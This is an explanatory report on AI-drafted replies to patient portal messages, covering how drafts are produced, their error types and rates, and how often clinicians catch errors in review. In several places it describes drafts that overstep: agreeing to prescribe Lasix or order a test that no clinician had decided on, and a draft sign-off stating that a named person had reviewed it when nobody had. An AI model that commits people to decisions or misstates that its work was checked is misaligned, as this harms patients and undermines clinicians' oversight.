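# AI-drafted messages to patients: what is needed before clinicians can rely on them

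## How does an AI-drafted message reach a patient?

Hospitals and clinics now answer many of their patients' questions in writing, and since 2023 a growing number have used large language models (LLMs) to draft the replies. An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes new text in response to an instruction. Its draft is text for a patient that nobody has yet approved. A doctor, nurse or other qualified member of staff reads the draft, then either sends it, with corrections if necessary, or discards it and writes a new reply. This step is usually called clinician review. It matters because an LLM can write a fluent sentence that nothing in the patient's chart or message supports (a fabrication, or hallucination) or leave out a warning or question that a safe reply needs (an omission).

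Drafting mostly happens inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software hospitals use for charts, orders, results and messages. Patients use the same system through the patient portal, a secure website or app where they read their records and write to their care team. Most of the studied messages began in MyChart, the portal made by Epic Systems, whose EHR had 42% of the US hospital market in February 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*.

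An LLM can draft replies to questions that patients type in the portal. It can also draft comments that a clinician initiates to explain a blood test or scan that the patient will see there. Clinic letters and discharge instructions are longer, and the model has to condense a whole visit or hospital stay.

AI-drafted comments on test results have spread fast. Clinicians at Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston health system, piloted Epic's tool for drafting them in December 2025 and have since used it to write over 55,000 messages. Epic reports that the tool saves an average of nine seconds per comment, and that patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages when clinicians started from the draft. However, clinicians chose when to use the draft, and they may have chosen simpler results, which prompt fewer questions anyway.

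Researchers have studied portal replies far more than other kinds of AI-drafted messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 366 studies of portal messaging up to September 2025, 35 of them on LLM-drafted replies. Most of those 35 used simulated or de-identified messages, so no patient was waiting for a reply. The studies that used live messages took place mainly in Epic's software, often with GPT-4.

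### Why hospitals want drafts

Messages from patients rose 153% between 2020 and 2025, from 0.99 to 2.50 per active patient per year, according to AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026). Researchers at NYU Langone Health published the count in JAMA in June 2026, using pooled Epic records of more than 140 million patients from 2,067 hospitals and 47,100 clinics. Office visits rose 17% over the same years and telephone calls fell only 6%, so the messages added to the existing work. Clinicians and their staff also wrote more, going from 4.59 to 5.70 messages per patient per year, according to Healthcare Dive.

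These messages wait in the inbox, the EHR's work queue of messages and results (called In Basket in Epic). *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that each message adds 2.3 minutes of work in the record. At the 2025 rate, a practice with 1,500 patients would receive 3,750 messages a year, which would take about 144 hours. This is a rough estimate, since nurses and clerks share the work and messages vary a good deal.

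Direct measurements are somewhat lower. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, timed primary care physicians at UC San Diego Health in 2023. Before one group of 25 physicians had drafts, they took a median of 26 seconds to read a message and 70 seconds to answer it, though a quarter of the replies took more than two minutes to write. Much of this work happens in the evening. Guo and colleagues cite a study of over 1,700 physicians in which requests for medical advice were associated with significantly more after-hours work, especially for specialists.

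### The forum study

The idea of an LLM drafting replies for clinicians to edit became prominent with a study that Ayers and colleagues published in April 2023. They drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where anyone can post a medical question and verified professionals volunteer answers. They could not use real portal messages because ChatGPT did not then comply with the US health-privacy law. In December 2022 they entered each question into a fresh session of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. For each question, three licensed health professionals compared ChatGPT's answer with the one a physician had posted, without knowing which was which. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations and rated 78.5% of its answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'.

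Length probably explains some of that gap. The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. When the researchers kept only the longest quarter of the physicians' answers, the preference for the chatbot fell to 62.0%. The evaluators were also study co-authors and did not check accuracy or fabrication separately, and no patients rated the answers.

The larger problem for a hospital is that neither the chatbot nor the physician knew the patient or had a chart. A volunteer's short reply to a stranger is an easy standard to beat, whereas a real portal reply may depend on last month's results or an appointment already booked. Ayers and colleagues concluded only that a chatbot might write drafts for physicians or support staff to edit, and that randomised trials should test whether this helps.

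The study still carries a lot of weight. In November 2026 Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, used it as their evidence on message drafting and concluded, from the literature they had examined, that researchers had evaluated drafting only outside clinical workflows. Their search missed a good deal. UC San Diego Health had switched on drafts for its primary care physicians by the summer of 2023, and Tai-Seale and colleagues published the results the following April. (Christopher Longhurst is a co-author of both the forum study and the live one.)

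### One message, from arrival to filing

When a patient sends a message through the portal, it often goes to an inbox that doesn't belong to a particular doctor. *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring* (Snider, 2026) describes the system at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, which receives about 16,500 messages on a typical day. Each message goes to the department the patient last visited, which has one shared queue for clinical matters and another for administrative ones.

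Software then sorts the message by type. At UC San Diego in 2023, only four types could receive a draft: refills, results, paperwork and general questions. Emory now uses 16 categories, and one message can belong to several. For example, a question about changing a dose after a blood test counts as both "medication" and "results". The category determines which instructions the model receives and can also determine which team receives the message.

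Those instructions form part of the prompt, which combines the patient's message with standing instructions and selected items from the chart. Staff at Emory store these pieces as "snippets". An instruction snippet might tell the model what to do under a certain condition, or just to be brief. A data snippet fetches something from the record, such as the patient's name. Emory's original prompt included the patient's allergies and appointments, and it asked the model to write as an experienced clinician in that department who knows the patient well. However, the model receives only the parts of the chart that snippets fetch, so the draft cannot reflect relevant facts elsewhere in the chart.

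The wording of the model's instructions changes what patients read. Emory's staff removed a line telling the model just to ask the patient to book an appointment. Some UC San Diego physicians had complained that their drafts did little else, perhaps because of similar instructions. When a patient asks for an explanation of symptoms, Emory's prompt has the model write a very brief response followed by three asterisks, which mark a gap for the clinician to fill.

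Staff revise the prompt when a new model writes differently. When Emory moved to GPT-5.1 in April 2026, the drafts became wordier and more often included advice about what to do if symptoms got worse. Staff added an instruction to leave out precautionary emergency advice unless another instruction asks for it. Clinicians who want such a warning in a reply may therefore have to think of it themselves.

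At UC San Diego, a draft usually appeared in less than a minute, and the physician could click "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". If the system had produced nothing after four minutes, the physician saw the message without a draft. Emory reminds staff in its training slides that they need not use a draft just because one exists. When a patient mentions symptoms that need investigation, Emory's policy is to telephone instead of using a draft. If nobody answers, staff send a short note asking the patient to call back or take appropriate emergency action.

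The clinician then edits the draft in an ordinary text box and presses send. At Emory, physicians, advanced practice providers and nurses may edit drafts once they have completed training, passed a quiz and attested that they understand the tool's limits. At UC San Diego, the system added a sign-off with the clinician's name and, by default, a notice that part of the message had been generated automatically and that the named clinician had reviewed and edited it.

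The EHR stores the sent reply with the patient's question, and its access log records the time of each action. Tai-Seale and colleagues used these time stamps to calculate how long physicians spent reading and replying to messages. Turnaround time instead runs from the arrival of a patient's message to the reply, so it can be days even when the reply takes a minute to write. The average request at Emory stayed open for 2.54 days in December 2025.

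Tai-Seale and colleagues printed an exchange that illustrates the editing step. A patient's knee had improved without treatment, but an elbow hurt. The 103-word draft expressed pleasure about the knee and proposed discussing the elbow, and possibly an x-ray or a referral for physical therapy, at the appointment already scheduled. It also explained that no test results had come in, where in the portal they would appear, and how to book another visit if the patient had more questions.

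The physician sent 59 words, keeping only the draft's first sentence, which was about the knee. The physician cut the passage on test results and the offer of another visit, and replaced the open-ended remarks about the elbow with an opinion. Without an acute injury such as a fall, x-rays were unlikely to show much, and a proper examination should come before exposing the patient to them. Tai-Seale and colleagues point out that the draft had strayed into clinical advice, which was outside its scope. It had also left out the reasoning that made the physician's answer useful. The unedited draft already stated that a named person had reviewed the message, with an Epic employee's name where the physician's would go, although nobody had reviewed it yet.

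### How widely hospitals use drafting

The best figure for how many health systems use AI to draft replies to patients comes from a 2026 survey of executives at 120 US health systems by the market-research firm Eliciting Insights. It found that 36% did, an 80% increase in a year, which implies about 20% in 2025 (Fierce Healthcare, *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*, 2026). The sample is small and the firm sells market research to companies entering this business, so the true share could be substantially higher or lower.

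Vendors' figures look larger because they cover more kinds of tools. Epic (2026) stated in March that more than 85% of its customers use Epic AI, which includes tools for billing and for patients as well as for clinicians. In August 2024, Epic's chief executive put drafting alone at 150 health systems and medical groups and a million drafts a month, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic touts new AI applications to streamline charting and bring research insights*.

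Hospitals differ in how widely they have introduced drafting. Emory began live drafting in primary care, urology and cancer care in September 2024 and has since extended it. BJC HealthCare and the WashU School of Medicine in St. Louis, whose clinicians receive more than five million messages a year, have opened the tool to all outpatient providers. Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, has been more cautious. In September 2026 it was holding off on 50 Epic AI features and planned to introduce them gradually under clinical oversight, according to *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features* (Diaz, 2026). Drafting has also been introduced in the Netherlands, where Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied its introduction in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*.

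A hospital can have the tool and still send few drafted messages. The utilisation rate, the share of replies that staff began from the draft instead of writing their own, was low in the live pilots that Guo and colleagues reviewed. WashU also appears to use drafts for a small share of its messages. Its five million messages a year come to over 400,000 a month, while it counts the drafts it produces each month in the "thousands".

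### Three degrees of reliance

Hospitals that offer AI drafts generally require a member of staff to approve every message. A manager at WashU described the rule as "no automation without clinician approval". Under this rule, clinicians can still differ widely in how much they rely on the draft.

A clinician can use the draft as starting text. They decide what to tell the patient from the patient's message and chart, as they would without a draft, and then take any wording that fits. The reply about the elbow seems to be an example. A mistake in the draft then wastes some reading time but is unlikely to reach the patient, because the clinician already has their own answer to compare it with.

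A clinician can also accept the draft's answer unless something looks wrong. This is faster, and most of any time saved would probably have to come from working this way. The UC San Diego physicians, who did a lot of rewriting, did not reply significantly faster with drafts. But a clinician who works this way catches only the problems that are visible in the draft itself. Nothing in the elbow draft is glaringly false, so a busy clinician could have sent it unchanged, and the patient would have arrived at the appointment half expecting an x-ray that the physician thought would show little.

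Clinicians can come to rely on drafts in this second way without choosing to. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and check it less carefully, and a run of good drafts encourages it. One of the UC San Diego physicians who rated the tool most highly still worried about missing inaccuracies when busy.

Clinicians are least involved when a draft is sent unread. None of the hospitals described here allows this for portal replies, but a hurried clinician could start from the draft and press send without reading it. The patient would still receive the default notice that a named person had reviewed the text. Epic has also built a separate product, Ask Emmie, an assistant inside MyChart that uses patients' medical records to answer their health questions without a clinician reading the answers. Sutter Health in California began using it in March 2026 and other organisations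 have followed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*.

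## What errors do the drafts contain, and how often?

Researchers keep finding the same kinds of error in AI drafts, but nobody has a good estimate of how often serious errors occur in drafts for real patients. Published error rates range from under 10% to over 70%, largely because researchers counted different things.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo et al., 2025) covers 23 studies of LLM replies to patients' messages, found by searching five databases in April 2025. All 23 took place in the United States, and most tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 16, the researchers used invented or de-identified messages outside any working EHR. The other seven tested GPT-4 inside Epic's software. The review classes these seven as live, but in at least one of them the drafts came from silent testing, in which the software runs on real messages and staff don't see the output.

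Hu and colleagues concluded that drafts generally matched clinicians' own replies in quality of information and were often more empathetic. They described the potential harms as minimal but listed fabrications, incoherent language and a poor grasp of context as common problems. None of the 23 studies involved patients who had received an AI-drafted reply during a pilot. The evidence is therefore mostly clinicians' opinions of the drafts and can't show what happened to patients afterwards.

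### Kinds of error

Fabrication is the error people most associate with LLMs. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared three drafting systems at the Mayo Clinic. One reply, written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, included a medication that was not in the patient's chart. An invented medication looks just like a real one in a fluent sentence, so a reviewer will usually notice it only if they know the patient or open the medication list.

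Outright fabrication seems fairly rare in the simulated studies. Of the studies Hu and colleagues reviewed, one asked three models 40 questions about vein disease and found a single case, and another found none in 31 replies about skin conditions. In both tests, though, the models worked without a chart, so they had fewer opportunities to make claims about a particular patient's record.

Omissions are harder to spot because nothing on the screen looks wrong. *Generative artificial intelligence responses to patient messages in the electronic health record* (Baxter, Longhurst and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of GPT-3.5 on 50 real messages that software had scored as negative in tone. The model answered each message twice, first with no instructions and then with one sentence telling it to answer concisely as the patient's physician. A patient with 23 years of severe pain had written that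 it was a miracle they had not died by suicide long ago. Without instructions, the model's reply included a suicide helpline. With the added sentence, the model expressed sympathy and asked the patient to book an appointment as soon as possible, but left out the helpline. The clinician's own reply hadn't mentioned one either. The instruction to be concise may well be why the model left it out. Emory's prompt contains similar instructions, so its drafts could lose such sentences too.

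A draft can also answer a question that the patient didn't ask, or agree to a request too soon. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 201 drafts that Epic's tool wrote with GPT-3.5 at a large academic medical center in Ohio. One patient asked about donating a kidney, and the draft gave information about donating blood. Another draft agreed to a request for a specific blood test, although a physician would first have wanted more history and an evaluation.

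Some errors come from chart data that is missing or out of date. In the study by Baxter and colleagues, a patient with pelvic pain asked whether the clinician had screened for pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the reproductive organs. The clinician replied that they had done so at the first visit, with an examination and three laboratory tests, all negative. GPT-3.5, even with the prompt, recommended an appointment for an examination and testing. The model had no chart in that experiment, but the same error can occur inside an EHR when the prompt includes too little of the chart. At the Ohio center, drafts for general messages drew on the patient's age, allergies and future appointments, but had no access to clinic notes. Drafts for clerical messages could use test results from only the previous 122 days. An old medication list can also cause errors, because the model will normally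 treat it as current.

Getting the urgency wrong may be the most dangerous error. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had oncologists judge GPT-4's replies to simulated cancer patients. Most of the replies they considered harmful misjudged the urgency of the situation or failed to convey it, and fewer were harmful because of errors in medical knowledge. GPT-4's replies were also less likely than the oncologists' own to tell patients to come in, and more likely to explain how to manage at home.

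*The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, includes a sample case that illustrates the pattern. A man two weeks into chemotherapy and radiation for lung cancer reports a week of unusual fatigue and trouble with daily tasks. GPT-4's draft explains that fatigue is common, gives five tips, including short naps and light exercise, and advises contacting the care team if it gets worse. The sample physician's reply also reassures him, but it first asks what other symptoms he has. Fatigue at this stage is usually an ordinary side effect, but it can also come from anaemia or an infection, and his answer would help distinguish between these causes.

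Drafts can also be too urgent. Baxter and colleagues found drafts that urged a prompt visit where the clinicians, who knew what they had already investigated, offered reassurance. Too much urgency is safer for the patient on the day than too little, but it causes worry and uses up appointments.

Generally sensible advice can still conflict with a patient's care plan. In the Mayo comparison, all three systems drafted advice that a man with prostate cancer repeat his PSA test every six months, which was the wrong interval for him. (PSA is a protein in the blood that doctors use to follow the disease.) Since all three made the same mistake, a hospital could not have found it by comparing their drafts. Another reply included an unnecessary instruction to fast before a PSA test.

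A draft can also commit a clinician to a decision that nobody has made. One patient in the study by Baxter and colleagues angrily demanded a prescription for Lasix, a drug that makes the body shed fluid. The model drafted a reply agreeing to prescribe it. In its actual reply, the clinic apologised and passed the request to a doctor.

Drafts replying to angry or distressed patients had other problems. When a patient threatened to report a doctor for refusing to refill an antidepressant, GPT-3.5 apologised and encouraged the patient to file a complaint. The clinic had opened a refill request the same day. Its staff often handled such messages with a telephone call or a visit, which a polite written reply could have delayed. With no prompt, the model also tended to mention that it was an AI, which reads badly to someone who has just accused their doctor of not caring. The one-sentence prompt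 mostly stopped this, but the model still encouraged the patient to complain.

Hu and colleagues also describe a study of messages about patients aged 12 to 17, which a parent may have written. GPT-4 correctly recognised the parent or other proxy 76% of the time. Two of its replies, fewer than 1%, disclosed confidential information that the writer had not asked for. Such disclosures were rare, but a disclosure to a parent can't be undone.

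### How often errors occur

The most alarming-sounding figure is that about 7% of drafts could cause severe harm or death. It comes from Chen and colleagues' simulation, and Hu and colleagues report it in roughly that form, but it needs explanation.

In 2023, at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, GPT-4 wrote 100 short cases of cancer patients with questions, and an oncologist corrected them. GPT-4 then drafted a reply to each, using a short summary of the patient's history, medications and latest visit. Six radiation oncologists, who did not know the source of the drafts, rated 26 each. Two physicians rated 56 of the drafts, so there were 156 ratings in total. Physicians chose "severe harm" in 11 ratings and "death" in one, together 7.7% of the total.

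However, physicians in the survey rated separately how likely the unedited draft was to cause harm and how severe any harm would be. The 12 severity ratings (7.7%) show how often a physician thought that any harm would be severe or fatal. The chance of a patient coming to harm would be lower than that, because physicians rated the likelihood of harm as "low" in 128 of 156 ratings (82%). The result is still worrying, because in the other 28 ratings the physician thought harm was more than a remote possibility, even though the cases were tidy and the model had a complete summary of the patient.

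Lee and colleagues looked for more ordinary faults. Their hospital revised its prompts over several rounds between late 2023 and spring 2024, and two physicians then judged 201 drafts from the last two rounds against a standard framework for good medical communication. They found only strengths in 26% of the drafts, only weaknesses in 27%, and both in the rest. Nearly three-quarters of the drafts therefore had at least one weakness, even after the revisions.

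Most of those weaknesses, which include weak openings and clumsy follow-up questions, would not hurt anyone. Problems with the information matter more, and 89 drafts (44%) fell short there. The most common reason was that the draft did not address what the patient needed to know, followed by a wrong assumption about how the clinic works. At least one reviewer marked the information as wrong in 21 drafts (about one in ten).

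Clinicians' replies have faults too. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024) compared them directly with AI drafts. In autumn 2023, 16 primary care physicians at NYU and affiliated hospitals rated replies to real messages without knowing whether GPT-4 or a member of staff had written them. They gave 344 ratings, covering 126 different AI drafts and 117 different staff replies.

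On a five-point scale, the drafts averaged 3.53 for information and the staff replies 3.41, which is no real difference. The drafts scored higher for communication (3.70 against 3.38). Physicians preferred 69% of the drafts, and 65% of the staff replies, to starting from a blank page. When physicians gave a staff reply a low score for information, they usually called it incomplete. They made that complaint less often about low-scoring drafts, which they more often called irrelevant. They described six of the 33 low-scoring drafts as insensitive to clinical urgency, a fault that also worried the oncologists in Boston.

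The best argument that the drafts' error rate is tolerable is that a faulty draft may be no worse than the reply the patient would otherwise have had. I would put limited weight on it, because the physicians were comparing how good the replies looked, and replies with similar scores could carry quite different risks. For example, a hurried nurse who knows the patient may leave something out, while a model that doesn't know the patient may recommend the wrong thing in a clear, polite reply.

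The Mayo comparison is the most recent, and its six raters could consult the patients' records. Cao and colleagues used 51 messages from January to March 2026 that called for clinical judgement. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for overall quality. The hospital also ran two systems itself, in which one model searched the record and another wrote the reply. These averaged 4.27 when GPT-4.1 wrote the reply and 4.39 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The clinicians thought that about 70% of the hospital-run systems' replies needed no editing, against 28% of Epic's. However, the invented medication and the needless fasting both came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average score. The clinicians mentioned these errors in free-text comments, and nobody counted errors systematically, so the study gives no error rate.

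Two other studies used larger collections of real messages. At Stanford, a physician found errors in 57 of 100 drafts (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, 2025). Half of the sample came from drafts that an automated checker had flagged, so the general rate is probably lower. Researchers working with Dartmouth Health analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians, according to Patient Care Online (2026). They tested the portal's own drafts and others from Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, Llama, Aloe and Qwen, and reported that irrelevant or inaccurate medical details were common across them.

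### Why good ratings don't show that drafts are safe

Many raters could not see the patient's chart. Lee and colleagues' reviewers saw only the message and the draft, and they assumed that any medication list or appointment the model had used was accurate. They could tell when a draft failed to address the patient's message, but not when it gave the wrong dose of a drug the patient takes, so their count of 21 drafts with wrong information is probably too low.

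Small and colleagues excluded 199 of the 576 messages they looked at, about a third, because a rater couldn't judge them without the patient's chart. Some depended on a laboratory value or medication name, for example. Drafts are most likely to get something wrong about the patient in these messages, so the favourable scores apply to the easier two-thirds. Cao and colleagues chose harder messages and gave their raters the records, but also excluded messages that depended on attached images or earlier conversations the models couldn't read.

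Raters also disagree with each other. Small and colleagues measured agreement between physicians rating the same reply, on a scale where 1 is perfect and values near 0 are little better than chance. Agreement was 0.11 for information, 0.09 for communication and 0.01 for whether the draft was usable. In the Mayo study, agreement was much better for empathy (0.61) than for correctness (0.25).

The samples are also too small to show rare harms. Suppose that one draft in 1,000 would seriously injure a patient if a clinician sent it unedited. A study of 200 drafts would have about an 18% chance of including even one. If the model drafted a reply to every message at Emory, it would write about 16 such drafts a day at that rate. Even if a study found no dangerous drafts among 200, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.5%.

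Average scores hide the few bad drafts that raters do catch. If raters gave 50 drafts full marks and one dangerous draft the lowest mark, the average would be 4.92 out of 5, better than any system in the Mayo comparison. To judge safety, a hospital needs to know how many drafts were dangerous and in what way, which an average doesn't show. The Boston simulation is more useful here than the studies with better scores because its physicians had to say how much harm each draft could do.

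### Test results, letters and discharge instructions

Replies about test results seem to be weaker than other replies. Epic's prompt for these messages automatically includes the patient's recent results, but the NYU physicians still considered no more than half of these replies usable. Small and colleagues recommended that hospitals focus on revising that prompt. In Ohio, 33 of 62 drafts (53%) in the clerical category, which included questions about results, paperwork and medications, had faults in their information, compared with 56 of 139 (40%) for general messages.

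Drafting a comment on a test result is slightly different from answering a question about one, because the model has no question to misread. The figures from Memorial Hermann's pilot cover time saved and follow-up messages, but not the accuracy of the comments. Patients may send fewer questions because an explanation is clear, even if it is wrong.

Hu and colleagues reviewed only replies, so hospitals can't assume the findings hold for clinic letters or discharge instructions. Those documents are longer and contain more facts, so the model has more to leave out or mix up. Someone who has just left hospital may follow the instructions for weeks, so listing an old dose that changed on the last day, or omitting a follow-up scan, could matter more than a clumsy portal reply. A hospital that has checked its portal drafts would still need to check these documents separately, against the full record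 of the stay.

### Which models researchers have tested

Most of these results come from old models. The Lee and Baxter studies tested GPT-3.5, and the Chen and Small studies tested GPT-4, all using versions available in 2023 or early 2024. The newest models named in the Mayo comparison, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. Emory's clinicians are already reviewing drafts from a later model, GPT-5.1.

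*Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* (2026) is the closest thing to a test of 2026 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5 and a local chatbot, HK Chat, answered 25 expert-selected questions in English and Chinese, and an expert panel judged the safety and usefulness of the answers. Because the study tested general health information, it can't show whether a model would fit its advice to one patient's history, which is where the Mayo systems made errors.

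Newer models would probably make some of these errors much less often, such as confusing kidney donation with blood donation or telling an angry patient to file a complaint, because better language ability seems likely to fix them. It would not fix errors that come from missing information, such as a pelvic examination left out of the prompt. The Mayo results are consistent with this, since the systems that searched the whole record scored far better than Epic's on completeness. However, those systems also used different models and instructions, so the search may not be the reason. The gap in correctness was smaller, and drafts from all three systems included the unsuitable PSA interval.

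## Do clinicians catch the errors when they review a draft?

Hospitals that use AI drafts count on clinicians to remove errors before a patient sees them. The closest tests of whether they do are small simulations. In the most relevant one, physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-written drafts, and edited the drafts before "sending" them to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained planted errors:

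- a misspelled medication name
- out-of-date guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- advice about a stomach bug for a child whose symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can be fatal without prompt treatment

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only five picked up the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited, Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports, so at least four of those who missed each error must have edited the draft. A hospital therefore can't treat an edit as proof that somebody checked the content.

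In a survey after the exercise, 95% of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 80% that they reduced mental workload and 70% that they were accurate. Fifteen agreed that the drafts were safe to use, but at least 14 of those 15 had sent a patient a message containing an error during the exercise.

The study has serious limits. With 20 participants, 13 misses are compatible with a true miss rate of about 43% to 82%. The four errors are only a small sample of the ways a draft can go wrong. No real patient was waiting, so the physicians had less reason to be careful, and they couldn't draw on knowing the person. On the other hand, people often take more care when researchers are watching, and more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so the physicians had many chances to become suspicious. Every message came with a draft, so the study can't show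 how many physicians would have made the same mistakes without one. Some might well have given the old vaccine advice anyway.

### Writing, editing and instructing

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) did include that comparison. In June and July 2025, nine ophthalmologists at Sankara Eye Hospital in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. They wrote a third of their answers from scratch and edited GPT-4o's draft directly for another third. For the rest, they typed instructions for GPT-4o to revise its draft. Three doctors answered each question, each using a different method, which gave 432 answers. Two other doctors then rated each answer without knowing which method had produced it.

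The answers that began as drafts did better than those written from scratch. Raters rated 14 answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with seven edited directly and five revised through instructions. Both AI-assisted methods also scored significantly higher for accuracy and completeness. Length probably explains some of the difference, since the doctors' own answers averaged 90 characters and the edited ones 335.

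Each method had its own errors. Doctors writing from scratch mainly left things out. One recalled constantly wondering whether they had forgotten something, especially when answering a question about the dos and don'ts of surgery, which needs a long list. Direct editing left awkward transitions between the doctor's words and the model's, and nine of those answers contained informal phrasing or mistakes in grammar or punctuation. When doctors instructed the model to make changes, the researchers found five cases in which it did so wrongly, such as removing the second sentence when asked to remove the third. The screen showed additions in green and deletions in red, which helped doctors notice these mistakes.

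The doctors caught some clear factual errors. GPT-4o's draft told patients that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery, and both doctors who worked from that draft corrected it. Another doctor objected to a draft that told patients to fast for six hours. That suits general anaesthesia, but cataract patients usually have a local anaesthetic and need to fast for only two hours.

However, the doctors who edited directly changed only 34 of their 144 drafts. Many of the other 110 were presumably fine, but some contained advice that the doctor would not have given. One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left in a draft's advice that they could do so after one week because it was "not completely wrong".

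These results look much better than those of Biro and colleagues, but there is no catch rate to compare because nobody planted errors in the cataract drafts or counted how many they contained. The questions were also general, and all nine doctors operate in this field every week. A primary care physician has to handle a much wider range of topics, and a portal reply may depend on details in the patient's chart. The raters were colleagues from the same hospital group, and no patients took part.

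### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can make a reviewer overlook a problem that the machine didn't raise or accept bad advice they would otherwise have rejected. Older studies of aviation and monitoring tasks, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found both effects in people using systems without AI. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributed these effects to how people divide their attention. Busy people put their effort into tasks that nobody else seems to be handling, and they are especially likely to skip an independent check. Clinicians with full inboxes work under the same pressure.

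Randomised trials can separate this effect from ordinary error by giving faulty advice to only some physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

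Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. These scores are averages over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three faulty ones, the loss on those was about twice as large. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped a little, but it didn't protect physicians from the faulty advice.

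Experience also offers only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

Someone asked to diagnose a case, as in these trials, focuses mainly on the diagnosis, while someone editing a reply to a portal message is also thinking about tone, length and the next message in the queue. Clinicians may therefore check a draft's medical reasoning less closely than the trials suggest, although many portal messages need much less reasoning than a diagnostic case.

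Anchoring is a related problem. People who start from a given answer tend to adjust it too little, even when they would have reached a quite different answer on their own. The doctor who left the hair-washing advice unchanged is a mild example. Another ophthalmologist in the study by Sharma and colleagues worried that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking". A clinician who has read a draft saying that a child has a stomach bug will probably read the mother's message with that diagnosis in mind.

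Unaided clinicians make some of the same mistakes, so it's easy to overstate this effect. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians conducted 260 simulated consultations, some with an assistant built on GPT-4o. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for physicians who couldn't see it. The difference was not statistically significant in a study of this size, and much of the apparent deference would have happened anyway. Some of the misses that Biro and colleagues counted may also have been errors that clinicians would have made without a draft.

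A reviewer's vigilance also tends to fall when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggested this might explain their results, since 14 of their 18 drafts contained no planted error. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would come to trust the system. Experiments usually contain far more errors than everyday work does. The trial in Pakistan put errors in half the cases, while a nurse reviewing real drafts might see a dangerous one only every few weeks. Detection in clinics could therefore be worse than in these studies, at least for errors that aren't obvious.

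The experimental evidence that omissions are particularly hard to catch is weak, although we would expect them to be. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that the physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. With only four faulty drafts, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

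Evidence from real messages suggests that clinicians miss omissions more often than visible faults. At Stanford, Chen and colleagues used an LLM to check 1,570 drafts from late 2024 and early 2025, of which clinicians had used 132 and discarded 1,438. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors and the discarded ones 0.69, so clinicians were choosing better drafts. They mostly avoided drafts with visible faults, such as the wrong patient's name or an answer that missed the question. Missed escalations and missing safety advice were slightly more common in the drafts they used.

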